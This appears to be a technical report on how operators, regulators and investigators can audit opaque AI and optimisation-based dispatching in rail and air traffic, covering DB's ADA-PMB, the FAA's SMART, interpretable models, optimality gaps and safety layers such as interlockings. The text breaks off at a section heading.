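# Auditing opaque AI dispatching in safety-critical transport: what operators, regulators and investigators can verify

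## How AI dispatching works and who has to check it

Dispatching means deciding the order, route and timing of traffic, such as which train enters a junction first or which way an airliner flies around a storm. Planners settle most of this in advance in timetables and flight schedules, and a dispatcher takes over when the day departs from the plan. *Railway Traffic Management Systems by Machine Learning*, by Toyama, Kobayashi and colleagues at Hitachi, traces the company's systems back to 1972, when a computer began controlling traffic on Japan's Tokaido high-speed line. Later versions used rules and calculation to work out the sequence of trains at busy stations. The newer element is machine learning, in which developers fit a program to data or simulated practice instead of writing out its rules.

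In this report, a dispatching system is any software that recommends or makes dispatching decisions, whether it uses machine learning, mathematical optimisation or both. It is opaque, or a black box, if the person who has to check a decision cannot directly see the reasons for it. Opacity is a more serious problem in transport than in a film recommender because somebody has to answer for the decision. This report covers what that person can establish about it.

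### From plan to movement

A dispatcher's decision takes effect through other people and equipment. On a railway, the dispatcher chooses the order of trains and passes it to the signaller, who authorises individual movements. The signaller requests a route from the interlocking, equipment that prevents conflicting routes from being set. The signal clears and the driver proceeds only after the interlocking grants the route.

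Large railways divide the dispatcher's job further. At Deutsche Bahn (DB), the German state railway, infrastructure dispatchers decide the order of trains on the network, while dispatchers at the train operating companies look after connections, vehicles and crews. In their presentation *KI in der Disposition für eine modernere Bahn*, DB managers Richta and Deutsch (2024) call dispatching a "team sport" because the data and the decisions lie with different companies.

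In aviation, an airline dispatcher plans a flight's route with the captain. An air traffic flow manager, who works for the air traffic authority, matches demand to capacity, mostly by holding departures on the ground or moving flights to other routes. The air traffic controller, not the dispatcher or flow manager, keeps aircraft apart and clears each movement, which the pilot then flies.

A safety layer of independent equipment, software or people blocks unsafe movements, whatever the dispatching system proposes. On railways, this layer consists largely of machinery. In aviation, it relies more on controllers, backed up by conflict alerts and on-board collision warnings. Because of this layer, a bad dispatching decision normally causes delays rather than deaths, but an auditor has to check whether that holds.

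### Two trains at a junction

In a hypothetical example, a freight train, F, reaches a junction at 10:00. The section of track beyond the junction can hold only one train at a time, and F needs 12 minutes to clear it. An express, E, arrives at 10:04 and needs 6 minutes to clear the same section, so one of the trains has to wait.

If F goes first, it occupies the section until 10:12 and E waits 8 minutes. If E goes first, the section stays empty until 10:04, E clears it at 10:10, and F has waited 10 minutes. On waiting time alone, F should go first. But the railway in this example counts a minute of express delay as 1.5 and a minute of freight delay as 1, perhaps because the express carries passengers with connections to catch. The weighted delay is then 8 × 1.5 = 12 if F goes first and 10 if E does, so the system recommends sending E first.

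Now suppose that engineers have imposed a temporary speed restriction on the section, but nobody has entered it in the system's data. F runs slowly anyway and still needs 12 minutes, but E now needs 11. If E goes first, it clears the section at 10:15, so F waits 15 minutes. If F goes first, E still waits 8 minutes.

| Order | Who waits | Cost on the recorded data | Cost with the speed restriction |
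|---|---|---|---|
| F first | E, 8 minutes in both cases | 12 | 12 |
| E first | F, 10 minutes, or 15 with the restriction | 10 | 15 |

E's slower run takes 5 extra minutes in either order, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The right choice is now F first, at 12 against 15, but the system still recommends E. Its arithmetic is correct, and the wrong recommendation looks exactly like a right one. The recommendation doesn't create a danger of collision, because the interlocking will hold whichever train comes second.

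### What the software does with a traffic picture

An optimiser is a program that searches for the plan that minimises a stated objective under stated constraints. For the junction, let *f* and *e* be the minutes after 10:00 at which the two trains enter the section. The optimiser minimises *f* + 1.5 × (*e* − 4), subject to *f* ≥ 0, *e* ≥ 4 and either *e* ≥ *f* + 12 (F first) or *f* ≥ *e* + 6 (E first). With two trains, anyone can compare the two possible orders by hand. Ten trains can go through the same section in 3,628,800 orders, and a real network has many junctions, each affecting the next, so practical optimisers rule out whole groups of plans without working through each one. The objective and constraints are still written down, even when the search is far too long for a person to follow.

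Developers train a learned model on examples, which might be several years of traffic situations and what dispatchers did in each. They adjust the model's internal numbers until its output matches the dispatchers' decisions. For the junction at 10:00, it might output the probability that an experienced dispatcher would let the express through. The weights of 1.5 and 1 need not appear in the model. If staff used to favour expresses, the model will tend to favour them too, whether or not the staff had good reasons. Other learned models only estimate when a train will arrive or how crowded a block of airspace will be, and a person or an optimiser makes the decision.

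In reinforcement learning, the program learns from practice instead of examples. It controls traffic in a simulator, receives a score for the result, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever scored well. In a simulated version of the junction, it would sometimes try F first, scoring −12, and sometimes E first, scoring −10. After many runs it would lean towards E in similar situations. The score is explicit, like the optimiser's cost, but the resulting behaviour is stored as a large set of numbers that no one wrote and that doesn't list the alternatives the program rejected.

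None of these methods would have caught the speed restriction, because each sees only the traffic picture that it receives.

### Railway systems on trial

DB has worked on at least two forms of learned dispatching. KI Dispo, which Richta and Deutsch presented in March 2024, serves dispatchers at train operating companies and aims at punctuality for passengers. (DB's infrastructure company was then piloting a separate assistant, ADA-PMB, built around an optimiser.) KI Dispo couples reinforcement learning to a digital twin, a simulation of the railway network that identifies coming conflicts. The learned part proposes actions to prevent them, and the simulation shows the dispatcher the effect of an action up to an hour ahead. Richta and Deutsch stress that the dispatcher "retains full authority to act". They also report that a dispatcher under pressure eventually loses track of the situation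 and cannot calculate what every decision will do. Both statements are plausible, but they are in tension, because the dispatcher keeps authority over traffic that has become too complex to calculate without help.

The second line of work is more ambitious and further from daily use. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Towards a Holistic Traffic Management System with Multi-Agent AI* (2025) describes research within DB's digitalisation programme on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which a model makes separate decisions for all trains in parallel. At every step of a detailed simulation, the model adjusts each train's speed and sets its next target point, and together these steps produce a new timetable. The researchers tested it on a simulated section of the real network around Magdeburg. It succeeded in every scenario confined to one busy station and in 94 percent of larger scenarios with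 up to 41 trains. Some of the larger scenarios included disruptions that forced trains onto other routes.

The model is attractive because it computed answers in under 30 seconds, while classical methods needed more than an hour with 35 trains, which is too slow for a dispatcher. But its 94 percent success rate leaves roughly one large scenario in seventeen without a good answer, so a railway that used such a model would need another program or a person to recognise those cases.

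Hitachi combined machine learning with a conventional rule-based program to replan timetables after a disruption. The learned part, which uses gradient boosting, imitates what control staff did in past disruptions, including expertise they find hard to put into words. The rule-based program then checks each plan against the traffic management rules and triggers a recalculation if it finds a violation. Toyama and colleagues tested the combined system on public data from Sydney's T4 line with a simulated two-hour interruption, and it produced a recovery timetable in about 10 seconds. They used a simplified set-up made for the trial and presented deployment on working railways as the next step.

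The manufacturer acknowledges, with unusual frankness, that models of this kind are black boxes that even their developers cannot explain. It also says that a railway must be able to explain to staff and passengers why it changed the timetable. It proposes displaying the model's changes in the same form as those of a conventional system. This shows a dispatcher clearly what will change, but it does not solve the original problem, because it does not explain why the model preferred that change to another.

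### SMART in the United States

The largest system now in operation is SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), used by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which both runs air traffic control in the United States and regulates aviation safety. In June 2026 the FAA gave the contract, worth $875 million over 12 years, to a small software company, Air Space Intelligence. Pope (2026) reported in *FAA picks ASI for $875M airspace system* that the company, which already sold airlines a planning platform called Flyways, beat the much larger Palantir and Thales.

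SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and control facility staffing, to predict where traffic will exceed what an airport or a block of airspace can handle. The FAA's pre-launch leaflet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, calls the system a "planning layer" alongside existing equipment, meant to help the agency and the airlines agree on routes and departure times before flights leave. SMART also recommends the order of arrivals, according to Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026), which draws on reporting by Ars Technica. The FAA currently closes off storms in large rectangular boxes, although real storms are irregular and often have gaps that an aircraft could safely use. ABC News' *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026) lists a clearer picture of such weather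 among the system's promised benefits.

According to *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026), FAA specialists in Washington analyse the system's output and forward recommendations to the national Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia. The Command Center sends them to the control facilities, where local management decides whether to carry them out. Controllers remain responsible for separation, and the software does not control aircraft. "It's always going to be a human that manages the airspace in America," Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said at the launch.

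It is less clear how much discretion this leaves the individual controller. According to Slashdot's summary, local controllers decide whether to accept a recommendation, but according to Ryan, facility management does. In an October 9 letter, more than two dozen members of Congress asked whether a controller may override a recommendation that local leadership has already accepted, and whether anyone keeps a record of it (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026).

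The FAA started using SMART on September 21, 2026, in the airspace around Washington's three main airports. Fifty days later, on November 10, it extended the system to all 22 en route centers, which handle aircraft between airports. The lawmakers had understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before national use.

By the FAA's count, SMART had by then helped reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. One flight from Tampa to Dallas saved 42 minutes. The total is fewer than four flights a day, and it includes only reroutes that went ahead. It doesn't show how often staff rejected a recommendation or whether they were right to do so.

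Three days after the expansion, the FAA halted departures across the country for more than four hours. People immediately suspected SMART, but officials blamed overloaded switches and routers in old telecommunications equipment. *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) quotes Duffy's reason for ruling out the new software, which is that it has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems behind controllers' radar displays. The investigation was still open when Duffy said this, but his argument is a good one because engineers can verify whether two systems exchange data without understanding the model inside either. The lack of a connection does not show whether SMART's recommendations are sound.

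Criticism of SMART has focused on that second matter and on the pace of the rollout. The signatories of the October 9 letter said that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports, and that some front-line staff had learned of the launch only days ahead or not at all. They also warned of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated recommendations, especially when overworked. *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that on October 13 most Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the FAA's safety risk management and performance measures. In a further letter on November 24, 24 signatories wrote that they had still received no substantive evidence of proper validation before the expansion, according to *Lawmakers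 Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026). They also raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the timetable, and asked for a reply by November 30.

These complaints are not equally strong. The request to the auditors included a fear that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information". Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are known to hallucinate, but a system that forecasts congestion need not contain one. Shepardson (2026), in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*, mentions only "predictive analytics", a very broad term. The October 9 letter asked the FAA which AI models SMART uses and how the agency had validated them. Without an answer, an outsider cannot tell whether the fear of hallucination is justified. The complaint about missing test evidence is much harder to dismiss, since the FAA could settle it by publishing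 the evidence.

### Who checks, and how long they have

The dispatcher is the first to check a recommendation and has the least time. At the junction, the dispatcher must accept or reject "E first" early enough for the signaller to set the route before F arrives at 10:00. That leaves only minutes, and the dispatcher may have other conflicts to handle. SMART gives FAA staff more time. They can consider changes hours or days in advance, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*, although the system also revises its recommendations as conditions change during the day. In both cases the dispatcher judges a single decision and may have information that the software lacks, such as the speed restriction.

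The regulator has months to examine the system as a whole. Its main document is the safety case, which argues, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A regulator might well ask how speed restrictions get into the data, how often one goes missing, and who decided that an express minute counts 1.5 times as much as a freight minute, but it would not ask whether E should have gone first on a particular morning. The weighting of minutes matters to freight companies, and German rules already forbid discrimination between operators in dispatching. SMART complicates the regulator's role because the agency that would ordinarily examine such a system from outside also bought it and uses it.

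Investigators arrive after an accident and may take a year or more. They have enough time, but the traffic picture from that morning has gone and the software may have changed. Hitachi builds its learned components as plug-ins that a railway can swap, because control systems stay in service for 25 years or longer and machine learning changes within months. The model in the control room when investigators arrive may therefore not be the one that made the recommendation. To find out that E went first because of a missing speed restriction, they would need the data and the software version as they stood at 10:00.

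## What makes a dispatching decision opaque

Even with the data and the software version from 10:00, investigators might be unable to explain why the system sent the express first. Four obstacles can cause this: learned numbers that nobody can interpret, a search too long to follow, a supplier's secrecy, and the examiner's lack of expertise. Distinguishing them is useful because the remedy for one does little for the others.

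### Four obstacles and their remedies

A railway could publish every internal number of a learned model without making the model any clearer, because no single number stands for a rule such as "expresses matter more than freight". It can instead build a model that people can read, or check the model's decisions from outside. Another program can also generate an explanation after a decision, but that explanation may be false.

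Every step of an optimiser's search follows a written rule, and the search is opaque only because it has too many steps for a person to follow. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) gives an example in which one train has 10 possible speed profiles between two main signals. Ten trains on such a stretch would have 10 billion combinations of profiles, as well as 3.6 million possible orders. Nobody could learn much from a log of that search. A short proof about the result, such as a limit on how much better any other plan could be, is more useful.

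Secrecy can make even a simple formula opaque. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the company released it. A buyer can address this kind of secrecy by writing access into the contract, preferably before signing, because the supplier may control the evidence after an accident. Access alone is not enough, however, since a supplier can hand over thousands of pages without making the logic of the algorithm's decisions any clearer. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes receiving information about an algorithm from being able to question that logic.

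Finally, the person examining a model may lack the training to understand it, even if it is public and readable to others. An optimisation specialist understands the junction's one-line objective, *f* + 1.5 × (*e* − 4), at once, but an investigator who trained in signalling may not. The specialist, in turn, may not think to ask about speed restrictions. Railways and regulators can deal with this by training staff, hiring both kinds of people, or translating the software's output into operating language.

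Most real systems combine several of these obstacles. ADA-PMB, the assistant that DB's infrastructure company is piloting, is a useful case because its developers chose the design partly to avoid opacity.

### Why DB InfraGO rejected a learned dispatcher

The infrastructure company, DB InfraGO, must treat all train operators equally, even though some belong to DB and others compete with them. Richta, Rittner and Große (2022), in *Automatische Dispositionsunterstützung mit ADA-PMB*, conclude that every dispatching decision must therefore be objectively traceable, which rules out most machine learning. Zieger and Richta write more cautiously that such approaches "seem not feasible". They argue that it is hard to explain why a learned model produced a certain solution and hard to prove that the solution is the best one.

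The duty falls on the infrastructure manager. On the train operators' side of the business, DB accepts an opaque model in KI Dispo.

DB had already tried using written rules instead. An earlier program resolved conflicts between two trains at a time, using rules that its developers had agreed with operating staff. According to Richta and colleagues, a year-long field test in 2011 and 2012 showed that it could usefully support dispatchers, but it never entered regular use. Although each rule was easy to read, settling one conflict can create another further along the line, and Zieger and Richta add that the performance of such rules is hard to measure. When DB moved to an optimiser, it gave up rules that people could follow in return for better plans and a way to measure them.

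### From snapshot to signal

ADA-PMB starts from a snapshot of the traffic, which includes the infrastructure, known closures, the timetable, the trains' reported positions and the routes signallers have already set. It works out the possible routes and speed profiles for each train. It then builds a mathematical model whose objective is to minimise total delay at customer stops, taking train priorities into account. The constraints cover running times, the order of trains and safe operation, among other things.

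Gurobi, a commercial solver, then has 60 seconds to find a plan. ADA-PMB uses the plan only if the solver has proved that it is within 10 percent of the best possible. To make this feasible, the developers divide the network into areas and often limit planning to the next 20 minutes. A typical target is for at least 90 percent of runs at peak times to meet the 10 percent limit.

ADA-PMB uses machine learning only to supply hints, which point the solver towards a promising part of the search. The solver can depart from any hint. Most of the traffic stays the same between runs, so many hints come from the previous plan. For the remaining trains, a learned model predicts a speed profile. The developers trained this model on past traffic situations and the optimiser's results, so it imitates the optimiser rather than the habits of dispatchers.

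Richta (2025), who heads the team, puts the resulting performance gain at up to about 10 percent in slides for a railway technology colloquium. The team also tested a model that predicted whether two trains should swap places, but left it out because it brought no significant improvement. The learned part of ADA-PMB therefore suggests speeds and never directly suggests which train should go first.

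Trains keep moving while the solver works, so ADA-PMB compares the finished plan with their latest positions, follows the plan as closely as it can, and turns the result into recommendations such as an overtaking or a change of track. In the pilots, a window beside the main control system shows the dispatcher which trains are involved, where, and how much time is left to act. If the dispatcher agrees, they telephone the signaller. DB plans to replace the call with a digital message, which the signaller would accept or reject after the dispatcher has accepted the recommendation. The two would need to talk only if they disagreed.

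Railway Gazette International's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support train dispatchers* (2025) gives December 2026 as the target for putting recommendations on dispatchers' main screens and the end of 2027 for the complete digital process. On parts of the Munich–Lindau line that have no separate dispatcher, the signaller receives the recommendation directly and makes both decisions. This removes one of the two human checks but leaves the interlocking in place.

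Around Frankfurt, staff followed 7,183 of 10,231 recommendations about merging trains, or roughly 70 percent. Richta estimates that punctuality improved by an average of 100 seconds when trains ran as ADA-PMB suggested, although the effect varied widely from place to place. Staff chose which recommendations to follow, so this average doesn't show what would have happened if they had followed the other 30 percent. They didn't necessarily think those were wrong, since Zieger and Richta report that some recommendations go unused because dispatchers under pressure have no time for the telephone call.

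### What an optimality gap proves

The optimality gap compares the cost of a plan with a lower bound, a cost that the solver has proved no plan can beat. Gurobi divides the difference by the cost of the plan. If the plan costs 110 and the lower bound is 100, the gap is

(110 − 100) / 110 = 0.091, or 9.1 percent.

This plan would pass ADA-PMB's test. The best possible plan might cost 100, 110 or anything in between, so 9.1 percent is the most that a perfect plan could save. (Dividing by the bound instead would give 10 percent, so an auditor needs to know which convention a supplier uses.)

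The junction shows where a lower bound comes from. The solver can begin by ignoring the rule that only one train fits in the section. Neither train then waits, so the cost is 0. No real plan can cost less, so 0 is a valid bound, but it is too low to be useful. The solver next splits the plans into those with F first, which cost at least 12, and those with E first, which cost at least 10. Every plan belongs to one of these groups, so the bound rises to 10. Sending E first costs exactly 10, which makes the gap zero and proves that no plan is better. This method is called branch and bound, and ADA-PMB also uses it. On larger problems, the solver keeps splitting groups and discards any whose bound is higher than the cost of the best plan found so far.

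This makes an optimiser easier to audit than a neural network, at least for the quality of the plan. An auditor can read the objective, recompute the plan's objective value from the delays, and force the other order to compare its value. The lower bound is harder to check because it depends on the solver's own work, and Zieger and Richta call Gurobi a "blackbox solver". A second solver could confirm the bound, given enough time.

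But much of this advantage comes from the bound, which an auditor can use to check any plan, however it was produced. An auditor could evaluate a neural network's timetable under the same objective and run an optimiser overnight to compute a lower bound. That would partly answer DB's objection that nobody can prove a learned solution is good, but it wouldn't help a dispatcher who has to decide within minutes.

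A small gap also doesn't explain the decision in a way a person can use. At the junction, the explanation is simple because the freight train's wait carries a smaller penalty than the express train's. In an area with dozens of trains, the freight train might be waiting because of a third train several stations away, and the gap would not identify that train.

The gap also doesn't show whether the weights are right. If the railway counted an express minute as 1.2 instead of 1.5, sending F first would give a weighted total of 9.6 and would be the better choice. The recommendation changes at a weight of 1.25, and the solver would report a gap of zero on either side. DB faces this choice of objective in practice. Richta and Deutsch describe ADA-PMB as aiming at punctuality across the network, unlike KI Dispo, which focuses on passengers. The two systems could recommend different orders at the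 same junction, and each could be optimal by its own objective.

The missing speed restriction also produces a zero gap. With the restriction in the data, E first would have an objective value of 15 against a lower bound of 12, a gap of 20 percent, and would fail the test. Without it, the solver correctly proves that E first is optimal, but only for track with no speed restriction. ADA-PMB has a milder version of this problem even when its data are complete, because the gap applies to the snapshot, while the recommendation comes from a plan the program has since adjusted to newer traffic.

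The 10 percent allowance matters particularly to an infrastructure manager that must not discriminate. If the junction belongs to a larger area, the solver might stop with a plan that sends F first and has an objective value of 110. Swapping the two trains would lower the value to 108. Against a lower bound of 100, the two plans have gaps of 9.1 and 7.4 percent, so both pass. The express would wait although a better plan existed, and the gap would not show this. Operators would have little cause for complaint if such losses fell at random, but every plan could still pass if they fell mostly on DB's competitors.

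When the solver has time to finish, the hints mainly affect its speed. When it runs out of time with several acceptable plans within reach, they may also influence which one it has found. To detect such a bias, somebody has to add up the delays by operator over many decisions. According to Railway Gazette International, Richta told a conference in November 2025 that the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's rail regulator, rigorously checks for bias towards DB trains.

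### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that organisations should instead use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. The form of these models is restricted so that people can understand them directly, as with a short list of if–then rules. DB's developers cite an article that she wrote with Joanna Radin, but their optimiser isn't interpretable in her sense because the reasons for its decisions remain hidden in the search.

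She starts from the claim that a post hoc explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful, because a completely faithful explanation could replace the black box.

She adds that people often have to combine a model's output with information that the model lacks. COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who doesn't know this cannot correct for it. The speed restriction is a similar case. A dispatcher will notice the mistake if the display shows that the system allowed 6 minutes for E, but probably not if it shows only "E first". For dispatching, this seems to be the strongest part of her argument.

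Rudin's most disputed premise is that organisations need not give up accuracy to use simple models, which she argues often perform about as well as complex ones when the data are structured and the features are meaningful. When she worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data. The team could interpret the results and use them to correct the data, which improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did. In another example, a model with three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

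Rudin accepts that interpretable models can take more computing and expertise to build, but she holds that in high-stakes settings a flawed model is worse than this extra effort. She derives a possible rule from her premises, which is that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. DB could apply this version to ADA-PMB by running its old two-train rules on the same traffic and publishing the difference in performance.

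Some in the rail industry agree with her about safety-related software. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), who work for the train manufacturer Alstom, write in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that only a model interpretable by design can currently guarantee a trustworthy explanation. They note that railways confine AI to uses that are not safety-critical. Dispatching is normally one of these uses, because the interlocking blocks unsafe routes. That weakens the premise about the harm a flawed model can do, but it doesn't affect the point about missing information.

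### Whether readable schedules cost more delay

Critics reply that interpretable models sometimes perform worse. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* states that such models cannot adequately represent many real problems, and cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. A railway could make the same argument for an opaque system that saves passengers time. Rudin's rule allows for this, since it forbids a black box only where an equally good interpretable model exists. The rule's effect therefore depends on how often such a model exists. The models in her examples mostly predict a single outcome, such as an arrest, whereas a dispatching system must choose a combination of actions in which each choice affects the others.

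Some of the best recent evidence on that kind of problem comes from *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026), a study of job shop scheduling, where factory jobs queue for machines much as trains queue for sections of track. Its method, ProRL, searches for a short program that chooses among five simple rules, such as taking the shortest operation first. One such program calculates a weighted sum of five features, including the share of machines that are free. If the sum is above zero, the program picks the job with the most work remaining. Otherwise, it uses a second sum to choose between two other rules. The researchers limited the programs to four levels because people find large ones hard to understand.

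The figures below show how much longer, in percent, each method's schedules took than the best known schedules for standard test problems.

| Jobs × machines | Best simple rule | Neural network choosing rules | Readable program | Best other neural method | Conventional solver, one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 17.7 | 17.0 | 9.1 | 6.5 | 0.02 |
| 50 × 20 | 16.6 | 16.7 | 7.1 | 6.7 | 2.8 |
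| 100 × 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 3.9 |

The readable program clearly beat the neural network that had the same five rules to choose from, which supports Rudin. It came close to the strongest neural methods and overtook them on the largest problems. But the conventional solver was far ahead on the smallest ones, and a railway that can afford to wait for a solver would lose a lot by switching. (These percentages measure the distance from the best schedule anyone has found, so unlike an optimality gap they prove nothing about schedules that nobody has found.)

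Hu and colleagues trained a separate program for each test problem, which is difficult in dispatching because a railway's problem changes every minute. A much shorter training run took about 50 seconds, just inside ADA-PMB's time limit, but the figure for the smallest problems rose from 9.1 to 13.6 percent. A readable program also still contains numbers that nobody has justified. In the example above, the share of free machines has a weight of −0.84 in the first sum. Anyone can see that number and work out its effect, but the program doesn't show why it was chosen over −0.5.

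### Scale and mixed traffic

Supporters of learned dispatching often argue that it scales better. *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (2026) argues that conventional optimisation and hand-written rules scale poorly in real time, and that engineers must redesign the rules when operations change. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's Magdeburg model, for example, was far faster than classical methods. Poor scaling is a serious objection to optimisers but a weaker one to Rudin's position, because a short program runs about as fast as the simple rules it chooses from.

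ADA-PMB also shows that an optimiser can work within a minute if its developers make the problem smaller, but this causes problems at the boundaries between areas. Each area passes its expected arrivals to the next but gets no information back, so a train may leave one area at a time that works well there and causes trouble in the next. The plan for the whole network can therefore be poor even when every area has a small gap.

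Mixed traffic is harder to assess. Zieger and Richta write that pure machine learning usually struggles when urban, regional, long-distance and freight trains share a line, but they give no measurements. The Magdeburg model coped with mixed traffic in most of its larger scenarios, so this no longer seems a reason to rule out learned models. Mixed traffic may be a bigger problem for readable models. A few rules might be enough on an urban line where all trains run at similar speeds. Freight trains that accelerate slowly and expresses that need to overtake require exceptions, and each exception makes the program longer and harder to read. The factory experiments didn't test this, because they had no equivalent of a slow train blocking a fast one for the next 30 kilometres.

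### What readability leaves undone

A model that people can read can still make bad decisions. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests, that imitates a learned controller for a power grid. The tree performed as well as a far larger model, and its first tests translate into operating rules. In one scenario, however, it allowed a spike in network load, possibly because it treated slightly different situations as the same. The researchers recommend filters on its actions and a conservative fallback for unfamiliar conditions. An auditor can see which distinctions such a tree makes, but must know the grid or railway to notice that one is missing.

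Reading a tree can also mislead because, as *No silver bullet* points out, the path to a decision may include conditions that made no difference. A dispatching tree might first check whether it is a weekday and then whether an express is due within five minutes, but send the express first on any day of the week. Someone reading the path would think that the weekday mattered. Software can remove the redundant conditions, and for decision trees it can do this quickly and exactly.

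Other researchers still use an optimiser to produce the plan and add learning to speed it up, as DB does. *Graph learning-assisted logic-based Benders decomposition for distributionally robust in-station train rescheduling* (2026) applies this idea to trains inside a disrupted station. A learned component assists an exact method that divides the problem into parts and uses failures in one part to rule out plans in another. The code is public, so secrecy is no obstacle. Hybrids like this can be faster without losing the proof that a plan is good, but they give a dispatcher who wants to know why F is waiting no better answer than an ordinary optimiser does.

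## Checking decisions without understanding the model

A dispatcher who cannot find out why F is waiting can still check that the plan breaks no rule, and a regulator can still measure how often such plans go wrong. Both methods examine only what the system does, so they work on a neural network as well as on an optimiser. Rule checking compares each plan with explicit requirements before the plan takes effect. It can stop a single bad decision, but only if somebody has written the rule that the decision breaks. Statistical testing counts failures over many decisions to estimate how often the system will fail in future. This can expose faults that nobody thought of, but a low average failure rate doesn't show that the next decision is safe.

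### How an interlocking grants a route

Suppose the signaller agrees to send E first and requests its route at 10:02. The interlocking checks the request against the routes it has already locked, and refuses it if F has a route through the same section. Otherwise it moves the points, the movable rails that steer a train from one track to another. According to Railway International's *Centralized control and safety protocols in railway interlocking systems*, it then needs confirmation that the points are in the right position, that the section is empty, and that any level crossing on the route is closed to road traffic. Global Railway Review also lists flank protection, which keeps other trains from running into the side of the route.

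The signal clears only when all these checks succeed, and the points then stay locked until E has passed. If the signaller withdraws the signal early, the points stay locked long enough for an approaching train to stop, as RailwaySignalling.eu's *Railway Interlocking* explains. If the equipment fails, signals turn red and the points stay where they are.

None of these steps uses E's predicted running time. If the unrecorded speed restriction keeps E in the section until 10:15, the track equipment still detects a train there and F's signal stays red. But a basic interlocking doesn't control E's speed, so the driver or separate train protection equipment has to make sure E obeys the restriction.

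### Checking the whole plan

An interlocking handles route requests as they arrive, so it may grant a series of routes that are each safe but leave two trains blocking each other half an hour later. An automatic conflict checker looks for such problems in the plan. It calculates when each train will enter and leave each section, and reports a conflict if any two trains would be in the same section at the same time.

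In the junction plan, E occupies the section from 10:04 to 10:10 and F from 10:10 to 10:22, so the plan passes. If F were due to enter at 10:08, the checker would find a two-minute overlap and reject the plan. Checking a plan is far easier than finding a good one, because ten trains form 45 pairs to check but can be put in 3.6 million possible orders. The checker can also be a short program that people can read, even when the model that produced the plan is opaque.

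Real traffic needs more rules than this. Zieger and Richta also list conflicts with closed tracks, with the timetable, and between journeys that need the same vehicle or crew at the same time. ADA-PMB doesn't consider vehicles and crews, partly because the data are unavailable. Its plan could therefore be free of track conflicts and still depend on a driver who is stuck on another late train.

ADA-PMB adjusts its solver's conflict-free plan to newer train positions, so an auditor should also ask whether anything checks the final version, including any changes the dispatcher makes.

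A conflict checker does not detect the missing speed restriction because it uses the same 6 minutes for E as the optimiser did. It approves a plan in which the two trains would actually overlap by 5 minutes, and the interlocking has to resolve the conflict when the trains arrive.

### Substituting a safe action

A runtime monitor replaces a dangerous action with a safe one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes one that protects F-16 pilots. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now. If that path comes too close to the ground, the monitor rolls the wings level and pulls up. It does not need information about why the aircraft is diving. In May 2016 it saved a student who had passed out in a steep turn.

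A monitor must act while a safe action is still possible. A train travelling at 40 metres per second that brakes at 0.8 metres per second squared needs 40² / (2 × 0.8) = 1,000 metres to stop. Suppose it is 1,100 metres from a red signal and the monitor checks every 2 seconds whether to brake. Two more seconds at this speed would leave 1,020 metres, so the monitor lets the train continue. Another two would leave only 940, so the monitor applies the brakes at the next check. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) uses a similar test, in which the monitor always permits braking but permits acceleration only if the vehicle could still stop in time afterwards.

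In dispatching, the obvious safe action is to hold a train, but the monitor sometimes has to do this early. If two trains meet head-on on a single track, holding both prevents a collision but leaves them stuck, so the monitor has to stop one before it enters the track. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this idea in a railway simulator, where the safety rule is that no train may ever become deadlocked. The default test has two trains on a 7-by-3 grid, so it provides little evidence about whether the method would work on a busy network.

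### The argument from the safety layer

These devices support an argument for accepting opaque dispatching. If the safety layer blocks every unsafe movement, even a terrible recommendation can only cause delay, and nobody needs to understand the model to know that the railway is safe. DB's Magdeburg research relies on this separation. Schneider, Roets and colleagues (2024) state in *Intelligent Railway Capacity and Traffic Management Using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a separate interlocking, not their traffic management system, is responsible for preventing collisions.

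Hobbs and colleagues note that a monitor doesn't become harder to verify as the system it supervises grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to verify it again whenever that system changes. A railway could therefore keep the same interlocking for decades, even if it replaced its learned dispatcher every month. But the researchers warn that a monitor doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the main system.

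The argument depends on four premises: the safety layer is independent of the dispatching system, the safety layer's data are correct, it covers every hazard, and frequent use of it does no harm. On railways the case for independence is strong. The other three premises are weaker.

### Independence and shared data

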